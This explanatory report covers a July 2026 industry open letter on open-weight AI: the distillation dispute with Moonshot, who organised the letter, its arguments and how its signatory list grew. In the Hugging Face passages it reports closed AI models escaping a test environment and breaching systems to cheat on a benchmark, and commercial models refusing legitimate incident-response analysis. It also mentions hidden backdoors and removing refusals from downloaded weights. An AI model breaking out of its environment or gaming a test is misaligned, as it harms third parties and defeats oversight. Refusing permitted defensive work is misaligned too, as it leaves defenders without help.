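# Who signed the July 2026 open letter on open-weight AI, and who did not

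## What the letter was and what prompted it

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the chip designer Nvidia, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on AI models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers, added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, whose business is much the same as OpenAI's, did not sign. The letter appeared eight days after a Chinese company launched a model that came close to the best American ones, while officials in Washington were discussing how to keep Chinese models of this kind out of American companies.

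### Open weights, closed models and distillation

To train an AI model of this sort, computers feed it text, check its guesses about what comes next, and slightly adjust billions of internal numbers so that later guesses improve. These numbers, called weights, together determine what the model does. After training, they are stored in files that the developer can copy like any others.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is open-weight. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the PDF of the letter, defines such models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The training data and code may stay private, so "open source", the phrase many officials and reporters use, usually overstates what the developer has released. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and customers can use it only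 through an app or a paid connection. A frontier model, whether open or closed, is one that ranks among the most capable at a given time.

A company that runs a closed model can correct it, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model, because every request passes through machines the company controls. A company gives up this control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy, which they can run offline, share, or retrain to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can remove the files from its website or release a safer version, but existing copies will still work. The signatories concede this in the letter: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control."

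Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, stores the answers, and trains a second, usually smaller model to answer in the same way. The second model picks up much of the first one's behaviour without the same costly training. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this as common practice, and nobody objects when a company does it with its own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's closed model against its terms of use. They don't need access to the weights, only a very large number of conversations, which are hard to tell from ordinary use. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company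 of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy legitimate customer might also produce.

### From Kimi K3 to the threat of sanctions

Officials in the Trump administration had been arguing about Chinese open-weight models for at least a year before the letter. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four efforts from 2025:

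- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
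- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who wanted light regulation stopped all four. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

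Then, on 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, placed it among the most capable models anywhere. But Moonshot wrote on its website that K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beat the other models Moonshot had tested. British and American government testers published a joint evaluation on 23 July and found K3's hacking skills significantly below those of other frontier models. Much of K3's appeal was its price. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), against $50 for Fable. That was still expensive for a Chinese model, as DeepSeek's V4 cost 87 cents.

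The argument in Washington and the letter both came before K3's weights were due to be available for download. After the accusation of 22 July, Park (2026) wrote in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* that their release was still four days away.

On 20 July Axios reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its unnamed sources described a revived push with several possible measures, and no rule had been drafted. One source expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban: procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had attacked the idea of a ban on X, writing that "the leading closed labs" wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.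 Anthropic later replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it switch between several routes into American models to avoid detection. He also said it had trained its models on GB300 servers, which contain advanced Nvidia chips and were either newly acquired or accessed through Thailand. In the same statement, Kratsios endorsed open-weight models and "legitimate AI distillation", but objected to large, covert distillation aimed at proprietary technology.

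Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling Fox Business that officials had found watermarks (traceable patterns in a model's writing) from American models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The second claim does little to support the denial. The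 accusation is plausible but remains unproven on the public record.

Bessent raised the possibility of penalties the same day as Kratsios's post, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. He wrote on X that where covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Commerce Department was meanwhile investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained restricted American chips, but an official told Schwartz that talk of blacklisting Moonshot was preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

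Also that month, closed OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese open model to defend itself because closed models restrict their use for security work. This gave supporters of open weights an example to cite. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the same attack led members of Congress to propose a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models, and a developer has no obvious way to build one into weights that strangers run on their own machines. By 24 July, companies that depend on open models had reason to worry about both measures aimed at China and safety rules at home.

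### Publication, and who organised it

The letter is three pages long. Nvidia hosted the PDF, and Microsoft posted the text on its website with a list of signatories that grew as others joined. The 25 original signatories include hardware and business-software companies such as Dell, ServiceNow and Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, developers that publish model weights, such as Meta and the French company Mistral, and two long-established open-source non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, increase competition and improve security, and that lawmakers should not confuse ordinary distillation with theft. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted on the day it came out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

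Most people learned of the letter from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who made it the subject of his first post on X, and many accounts have since treated it as his. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) calls it "Jensen Huang's letter", the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried attributes its words to Huang, and Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* describes the effort as "Nvidia-organized". The developer and blogger Simon Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the letter was "shepherded by Microsoft", but does not say how he knows. Shepard, reporting for Bloomberg, says Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort together, and Axios calls it an "industry letter".

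The letter does not single out Huang. It names no author, carries no individual signatures, and lists the organisations alphabetically, with Nvidia eighteenth. Huang's post introduces it as "a letter @NVIDIA signed", which would be an odd description if he had written it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also shared the letter.

The New York Times, as summarised by The Decoder, gives the fullest account of the background. It reports that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to restrict Chinese rivals and so secure their own position in the market. The executives worked out a counter-argument through private messages, phone calls and video conferences, and Huang became its public face. This account covers the wider campaign but does not establish who wrote the letter, and Google was not among the first 25 signatories.

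Some minor evidence points to Microsoft. It kept the public list of signatories, so it presumably handled the names added later. Microsoft (2026) also posted a version of the PDF in August with a file name ending in "V8b", which looks like a working-draft label. But the file dates from after the launch, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the first version.

The evidence favours Bloomberg's description that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort jointly and that Huang did the most to publicise the result. "Huang's letter" is fair shorthand for how the public heard of it, but there is little evidence that he wrote it. None of these accounts names a drafter or the person who collected the first signatures.

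### What Washington has done since

The administration did not ban Chinese open-weight models. According to the New York Times, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had debated options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

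It is hard to say how much of this the letter achieved. It was one part of a larger lobbying effort, and the four efforts of 2025 had failed without it. Diplomacy also discouraged hard measures. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September, and industry officials expected no such measures before the visit.

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release, but it did not cover open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework asks developers to voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. An open-weight model could still be reviewed later if its abilities jumped. The framework spared American publishers of open weights a test but did not settle the question of Chinese ones. It depends on the developer's cooperation, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework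 means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3".

The firmest restriction came in late July, around the time of the letter, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order did not become public until 19 October. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reports that it also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The department's reasons included the location of DeepSeek's servers in China and the access Chinese authorities might gain to American data. Those reasons fit DeepSeek's own online service well, but they fit less well when an American supplier runs the downloaded weights on American machines. The order still covers some such products. It does not apply to private companies'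 own use of DeepSeek or to other Chinese developers. A bill from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, would extend the exclusion to all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries. It had not passed when the Select Committee on the CCP published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) on the day of the announcement.

American companies, meanwhile, kept adopting Chinese models. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), another Reuters story. In September Reuters had found an Alibaba model running the search function on a US government website. By 20 November officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over their models. They were discussing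 a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea of required disclosure had much support.

Pressure on the developers has instead come through limits on their access to chips. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such measures can delay the next Kimi model but don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

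The congressional investigation that Moolenaar and the House Homeland Security Committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, opened in April ended with a joint report on 20 November. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and it recommends penalties for such extraction. It also finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and its first group of recommendations is about building one.

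## What a signature commits a company to

The House report and the letter both call for strong American open-weight models, but the letter's signatories don't commit to building or publishing any. Every request in the letter's three pages is addressed to policymakers, so a company can support all of them without changing what it sells.

### The comparison with open-source software

The letter opens with the 1980s, when early open-source programmers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Most of the internet and parts of the American military now run on software from that movement. The signatories see "a similar choice" in AI. They think American leadership depends less on having the best model than on whether open AI spreads through every sector of the economy.

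The comparison works well for copying and adapting. Downloaded weights, like source code, stay usable even after the supplier has gone out of business.

The comparison with open-source software works less well for inspection, which matters for the safety claims later in the letter. A programmer can read source code line by line and work out what it will do, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. Wang Zhiyuan, writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu the day after the letter appeared, objects that the argument shifts from "transparent, so safer" to "testable, so safer", though testing is the weaker guarantee. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that holding the weights cannot prove a model has no backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. The comparison still partly holds, because researchers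 with the weights can run experiments on a model's internals that a closed model's customers cannot.

The letter then makes three claims about economics. Open weights widen access, because a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. They increase competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They also give customers control, because an organisation can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier.

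Little of this is disputed. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open weights expand access, competition and customer control, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Supporting these claims therefore doesn't distinguish the signatories from Anthropic, the best-known company that didn't sign.

How much a customer gains also depends on hardware and licences, which the letter does not discuss. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, so running the model requires an expensive server with several AI chips. Moonshot's licence lets companies download and retrain K3, but those earning large revenues from reselling access to it need a separate agreement. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Both models fit the letter's definition of open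 weights.

### From the loss of control to the safety argument

The signatories then concede that open weights carry risks, because developers lose control over the weights once they publish them and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They conclude that prohibition is the wrong response. That may well be right, but they don't discuss any options between a ban and no rule at all. For example, a developer could test a model before publishing it or let a limited group use it first. The signatories' concession is a good argument for such steps, because a developer can't take the weights back after publishing them.

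In the PDF that Nvidia hosts, the signatories come close to a position on this when they favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" over an assumption that closed systems are safer. If the phrase means that harm must occur in the world before a rule applies, the rule will come too late for weights that thousands of people have already copied. If a demonstration in a laboratory is enough, the phrase is compatible with testing before release. Because the phrase allows both readings, supporters and opponents of such testing can both sign the letter.

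The signatories argue for openness on the grounds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that many outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They conclude only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a similar case but accepts as fair the criticism that open-weight models lack the guardrails of closed ones.

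The central question is whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, given that both can download the same files. Amodei doubts that they do, especially in biology, where a defence can take years to prepare. The letter contains no evidence either way. In the days around the launch, its supporters repeatedly cited the breach of Hugging Face earlier that month as evidence.

### The Hugging Face case

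After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to closed frontier models over commercial connections. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log consisted largely of attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused "a large part of that work".

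The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected. None of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in the log left the company.

For this job, a downloaded model had two advantages over a rented one: no provider could refuse the work, and sensitive material stayed in-house. The case also counts against a ban on Chinese models, which would have forced Hugging Face to find a different model during an emergency.

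It is much weaker evidence for the broader claim that openness favours defenders, because the refusals came from a policy that providers can change. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. That is only a partial answer, because Hugging Face was admitted after the attack, and an unapproved small company would meet the same refusals when it needed help.

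GLM-5.2 was also well short of the frontier. ComplexDiscovery reports that it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 57, about three points behind the strongest closed model. A defender therefore got what it needed from a model about nine points below the best. This supports keeping good open-weight models available, but it doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of their most capable ones.

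The attacking models were closed, and their own developer was running them with their tendency to refuse hacking requests deliberately reduced for a test. The signatories can fairly cite this as a dangerous failure of a closed system. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can reduce its refusals in the same way, and permanently. One incident without an open-weight attacker doesn't show how often such attackers will appear or how much they will gain. To find out, researchers would need to compare many incidents and count how often attackers and defenders used open models.

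Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company earns its money from open models and was among the letter's first 25 signatories, so its restraint deserves some weight.

### The requests, and the line around distillation

The signatories want policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared training assets such as datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad. They do not specify a funding amount, an agency or a bill.

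The word "premature" in these requests implies that some restriction might be justified at some point, but the signatories don't say what would justify it, whether a bad test result, a serious incident or models reaching a certain level of ability. So a company that expects to support limits next year can sign alongside one that would always oppose them.

The last substantive passage supports distillation, which Willison calls the one surprising part of the letter. The signatories describe distillation as a widely used technique in the tradition of learning from existing technology. They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they want governments and companies to address through targeted legal and commercial measures.

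It is unclear what the word "unlawful" covers. If a start-up pays for an ordinary account with a closed model, collects a million answers, and trains a competing model on them in breach of the terms of use, it has broken a contract. Washington, Beijing and the AI companies were arguing in part about whether it has also stolen intellectual property, and the letter doesn't settle that. Using fraudulent accounts is easier to call unlawful, but the letter doesn't mention those either. Wang objects that the signatories place contested conduct within a broad, respectable tradition without saying where the tradition ends.

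The passage is therefore compatible with almost every position in the dispute. A closed-model developer can sign and regard its Chinese competitors as the unlawful extractors, and a start-up that trains on other companies' outputs can sign and regard itself as part of the tradition. Two days earlier, Kratsios had drawn much the same distinction as the passage does.

### What the letter leaves out

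No signatory promises to release a model, keep an existing one available, or publish anything by a given date. The July 24 letter does not mention China or its models, and this was a choice, because plainer wording was possible. ComplexDiscovery reports that two days earlier nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, had written to President Trump and other officials asking them not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models. Companies that want to protect those models can sign the July 24 letter, and so can companies that care only about American ones.

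The letter also sets no level of ability, in hacking or biology for instance, above which a developer should keep its weights private. It takes no position on mandatory pre-release testing. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. Signing the letter does not commit a company to defending that arrangement or asking for a stricter one.

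Signing the letter does not oblige a company to publish its weights, lower its prices or change its terms of use. Even a company that sells access to one closed frontier model and has never published any weights can agree with the letter's history of open-source software. It can also agree that customers should use cheap models for routine tasks, because the letter reserves "genuine frontier problems" for models like its own. More public money for computing would not harm it, and the passage on distillation acknowledges its complaint about others copying its model. Microsoft's page shows the same text above a plain list of names, so later signatories accepted no extra commitments.

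Such a company does take a small risk, because it may face more competition from free models if policymakers follow the letter's advice. But one signature among many barely changes the chance that they will, and the company still gets full credit for signing.

### Why a free statement is weak evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the receiver cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. The employer has a demanding job for an able worker and an easier one for a less able worker. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her even though her claim is cheap talk. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high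 ability whatever the truth is, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes and shows that a message can convey more when the interests of sender and receiver are closer. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives a version simple enough to solve by hand.

Let θ be the truth, which only the sender knows and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to θ. The sender wants the action to equal θ + b, where b measures the wish to exaggerate. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. An exact report of θ cannot be credible, because the sender would always add a little. A rough report can be. Suppose the sender has two messages, "low" and "high", and uses "high" whenever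 θ is above some cutoff c. The receiver responds to each message with the average of its range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A sender exactly at the cutoff must find the two responses equally good, so the sender's ideal, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and "high" rules out only the bottom 30 per cent of the range. When b reaches 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero, so every sender chooses "high" and the message carries no information.

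For the letter, θ is how far a company will actually go to support open weights, and the two messages are signing and not signing. Nobody has measured b for any AI company, so this is only an illustration. But software developers like open models, so a company that wants their business has a reason to look more committed than it is. In that case, a signature shows, at best, that the company is not among the least committed.

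Farrell and Rabin propose two checks for statements about what a speaker plans to do. The first is whether the speaker would want listeners to believe the statement only if it were true. The second is whether the speaker would have a reason to follow through once listeners believed it. A closed-model company that hinted it would publish its best weights would fail both. It would gain goodwill whether or not it meant the hint, and goodwill alone is a poor reason to give away its main product. A chip company's support for open models is easier to believe, since more models mean more demand for chips. But this reason to believe it comes from the company's source of income, which was public before anyone signed.

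Farrell and Rabin reject the view that cheap talk never matters, and they note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. Signing a public letter also carries a small risk, because reporters can quote it if the company later lobbies against the letter's position. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a company's intentions, and the company's conduct is better evidence.

For a statement to count as stronger evidence, a company that doesn't mean it must have something to lose. A policy brief from CSET describes four ways to attach such a cost, and each has an equivalent for open weights:

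- A company can tie its hands with a specific public promise, such as a date by which it will publish a named model.
- It can sink a cost at the start. Publishing the weights of a strong model does this, since the company gives up sales and cannot take the files back.
- It can accept costs in instalments, for example by publishing each new generation of models or paying for repeated outside tests.
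- It can spend money up front that it may recover later, as it would by building safety tools that make future releases cheaper to check.

A company cannot undo a release, which makes the release both risky and persuasive evidence of commitment.

Companies may not keep even explicit promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the eight safety commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked each company's publications for evidence that it had met each one. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company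 that kept its security work secret would score too low.

Ten of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments later signed the July letter, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The commitments were vague, but researchers could still score companies against them. They couldn't do the same with the letter, because it doesn't commit signatories to any action. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public checking. A company could meet all three conditions by promising to publish weights of a stated quality, under a stated licence, within six months of launching a closed model.

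### Four questions for every company

The letter's gaps suggest what to ask a company, whether or not it signed.

1. Does it oppose a ban on open-weight models? The signatories oppose "premature" restrictions, which is close to a yes but leaves room for later ones. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* also rejects a ban on such models "as a category", so this question alone does not divide signatories from the main holdout. A useful answer would cover Chinese models as well as American ones.

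2. What weights does it release, how close are they to its best model, and under what licence? A company that publishes small or old models while keeping its best one closed gives up much less than a company that publishes everything. The licence matters because it determines whether a customer can build a business on the model or only experiment with it.

3. Does it support mandatory testing that covers open models? A company can oppose a ban and still want this, as Anthropic does. David Sacks objects to what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he argues that models would wait in line for approval while China imposed no such delay. Companies that publish weights have a further worry. A serious test would have to measure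 what a model can do once users have stripped out its refusals. If a very capable model could never pass, the test would work as a ban on publishing it. Whether a company accepts that outcome reveals more than whether it likes testing in general.

4. How does it want the law to treat distillation? The answer should cover the case the letter avoids, a paying customer who breaks the terms of use, and whether any penalty should reach companies that merely run the resulting model. It should also address proof. ComplexDiscovery expects any legal case to depend on access logs, account and payment records, and the history of the training data. The closed-model developer holds much of the first two, so a company that wants harsh penalties should be willing to show its evidence.

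## How the list grew from 25 names to more than 270

News reports disagree about which companies signed the letter and when, mostly because it has two lists of signatories. The launch list is the 25 names in the PDF that Jensen Huang shared on 24 July. The live list is the one on Microsoft's website, which grew to 273 names. By Sunday 26 July, OpenAI and Google were on the live list but not in the PDF.

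### The first 25

Nvidia's PDF lists the launch signatories in a single alphabetical block. They span many categories of organisation, and most later signatories fall into the same categories.

| Kind of organisation | Launch list | Some later arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | Dell Technologies, Nvidia | AMD, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Lenovo |
| Model developers | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Cohere, Google, OpenAI, Sakana AI, SpaceX |
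| Cloud, business software and security | Box, CrowdStrike, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, ServiceNow | Amazon, Databricks, Palo Alto Networks, SAP, Snowflake |
| AI tools and services | Arena, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Replit | GitHub, LangChain, Ollama, Together AI |
| Other industries | Mariana Minerals (mining), Telnyx (telecoms) | Comcast, DoorDash, Siemens, Spotify, Uber |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | 1789 Capital, ARK Invest, General Catalyst |
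| Non-profits and lobby groups | American Innovators Network, The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation |

The groups are rough. IBM and Microsoft also publish models of their own, and Meta earns its money from advertising.

The main absentees from the launch list were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three big American developers whose AI businesses rely mainly on closed models. Tom's Hardware wrote on launch day that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only of models they had built themselves, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud.

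Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses, was not among the first 25 either, although accounts of the launch often include it. Microsoft's August version of the PDF lists all 273 names but is still dated July 24, 2026, and its text is the same as in Nvidia's PDF except for a hyphen. A reader who doesn't know about the earlier version could conclude that Cohere, OpenAI and Amazon all signed on the first day.

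### Ten days of growth

Microsoft's page seems to have started with the same 25 names as the PDF. The State of AI, a small news site, reported that the letter launched on Microsoft's website with 25 signatures.

The first additions came within about a day. Daily News' *OpenAI and Nine Others Join Coalition Supporting Open-Weight AI Models*, an aggregator's summary online by 25 July, put the total at 35 and named OpenAI, Cisco, GitHub and Cohere among the ten newcomers. An aggregator is weak evidence by itself, but TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) also reported OpenAI's signature the same day.

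The next count, 50, comes from the Chinese technology site IT Home. IT之家's *AI开源公开信签署企业增至50家，包含谷歌、AMD等* (2026) appeared at 11:05 a.m. on 26 July in China, which was 11:05 p.m. on Saturday in New York, so the list had doubled in about a day and a half. A story carried by the trading platform Webull also says the list doubled from 25 to 50, with OpenAI, Google, AMD and Cisco among the additions. IT Home's article wrongly counts Y Combinator among the new names, though the start-up investor was on the launch list.

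After that weekend the dates are less exact. The newsletter ninzaverse counted 133 names in an undated issue, which must have appeared between IT Home's count and 2 August, when Willison gave a count of 235. Willison first wrote that passage for a sponsors' newsletter, so his count may be slightly older than its date. If the dates are accurate, about 185 organisations joined in the week after IT Home's count, or roughly 25 a day.

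Microsoft then announced "more than 270" signatories as of 3 August. The list has 273 names, including all 25 from the launch, so 248 organisations joined later.

The total slightly overstates how many companies decided separately to sign, because it counts both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Google signed once, with no separate entry for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The signatories also vary greatly in size, but Amazon and a start-up with a handful of employees each count as one. The growth from 25 to 273 names shows that the letter was popular across the technology industry, particularly among young AI companies. But four or five large names changed its political weight more than the other 240 or so did.

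The list stopped growing after 3 August. Microsoft's page still had the same names on 18 September and 25 November. By 8 September, Microsoft had written on a separate contact page, "We are no longer adding new signatories", and was inviting companies to get in touch about "future initiatives" instead. It gave no closing date, but the list probably closed on 3 August or shortly afterwards.

### When the best-known latecomers joined

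Microsoft's page does not show when each name was added, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a log of additions. The only way to date a signature is therefore to compare the last report without the company's name with the first report that includes it.

| Company | Last evidence that it was missing | First evidence that it had signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Launch list, 24 July | TechRadar and Daily News, 25 July |
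| Cohere | Launch list, 24 July | Daily News, 25 July |
| Google | TechRadar, 25 July | IT之家, 26 July in China |
| Amazon | IT之家, 26 July in China | ninzaverse, undated; Willison, 2 August |
| SpaceX | Launch list, 24 July | ninzaverse, undated; Microsoft's page, 3 August |

OpenAI joined within about a day of the launch, either late on the Friday or on the Saturday. Cohere had signed by 3 August, but the date it joined is a little less certain because it comes from one aggregator.

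Google's signing date is the most precisely known of the five. TechRadar checked the updated list on 25 July and found OpenAI but not Google. By late that evening in New York, IT Home listed Google among the new names. Google therefore almost certainly signed on Saturday 25 July, American time, which fits the weekend date that Axios gave.

IT Home noted that Amazon was missing when the list had 50 names, but Amazon had signed by the time ninzaverse counted 133. The list passed 133 well before it reached 235, so Amazon probably signed in the last days of July.

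SpaceX's signing is harder to date because it is easily confused with Elon Musk's own endorsement. *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Musk declared full support for the letter on X at the launch. But neither SpaceX nor xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was among the first 25 signatories. SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year, so when SpaceX's name appeared on the live list, it covered both. The list still has no entry for xAI under its own name, but reports that count it among the absentees are misleading because SpaceX's signature includes it.

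### How correct reports came to contradict each other

Much of the early coverage was accurate when written. On 24 July Fortune (2026) called OpenAI and Anthropic "notably absent", and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* also listed Google as absent. A day later TechRadar reported in a headline that OpenAI had "quietly" signed. Both sets of reports are still online, so a search for whether OpenAI signed can return either.

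Huang made the confusion worse by sharing the letter as a PDF. According to The State of AI, his post had passed eleven million views by that afternoon, so many people saw a version that was about to go out of date. People who follow his post months later still see that version. Fortune (2026) was one of the few outlets to explain the difference, noting on 28 July that Microsoft had posted the same letter with a longer list that included OpenAI.

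Time zones added to the confusion. The Chinese business outlet Yicai published the analysis *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) on the morning of 25 July, Shanghai time, when it was still late evening on 24 July in New York. The analysis has the same date as TechRadar's report but describes an earlier version of the list.

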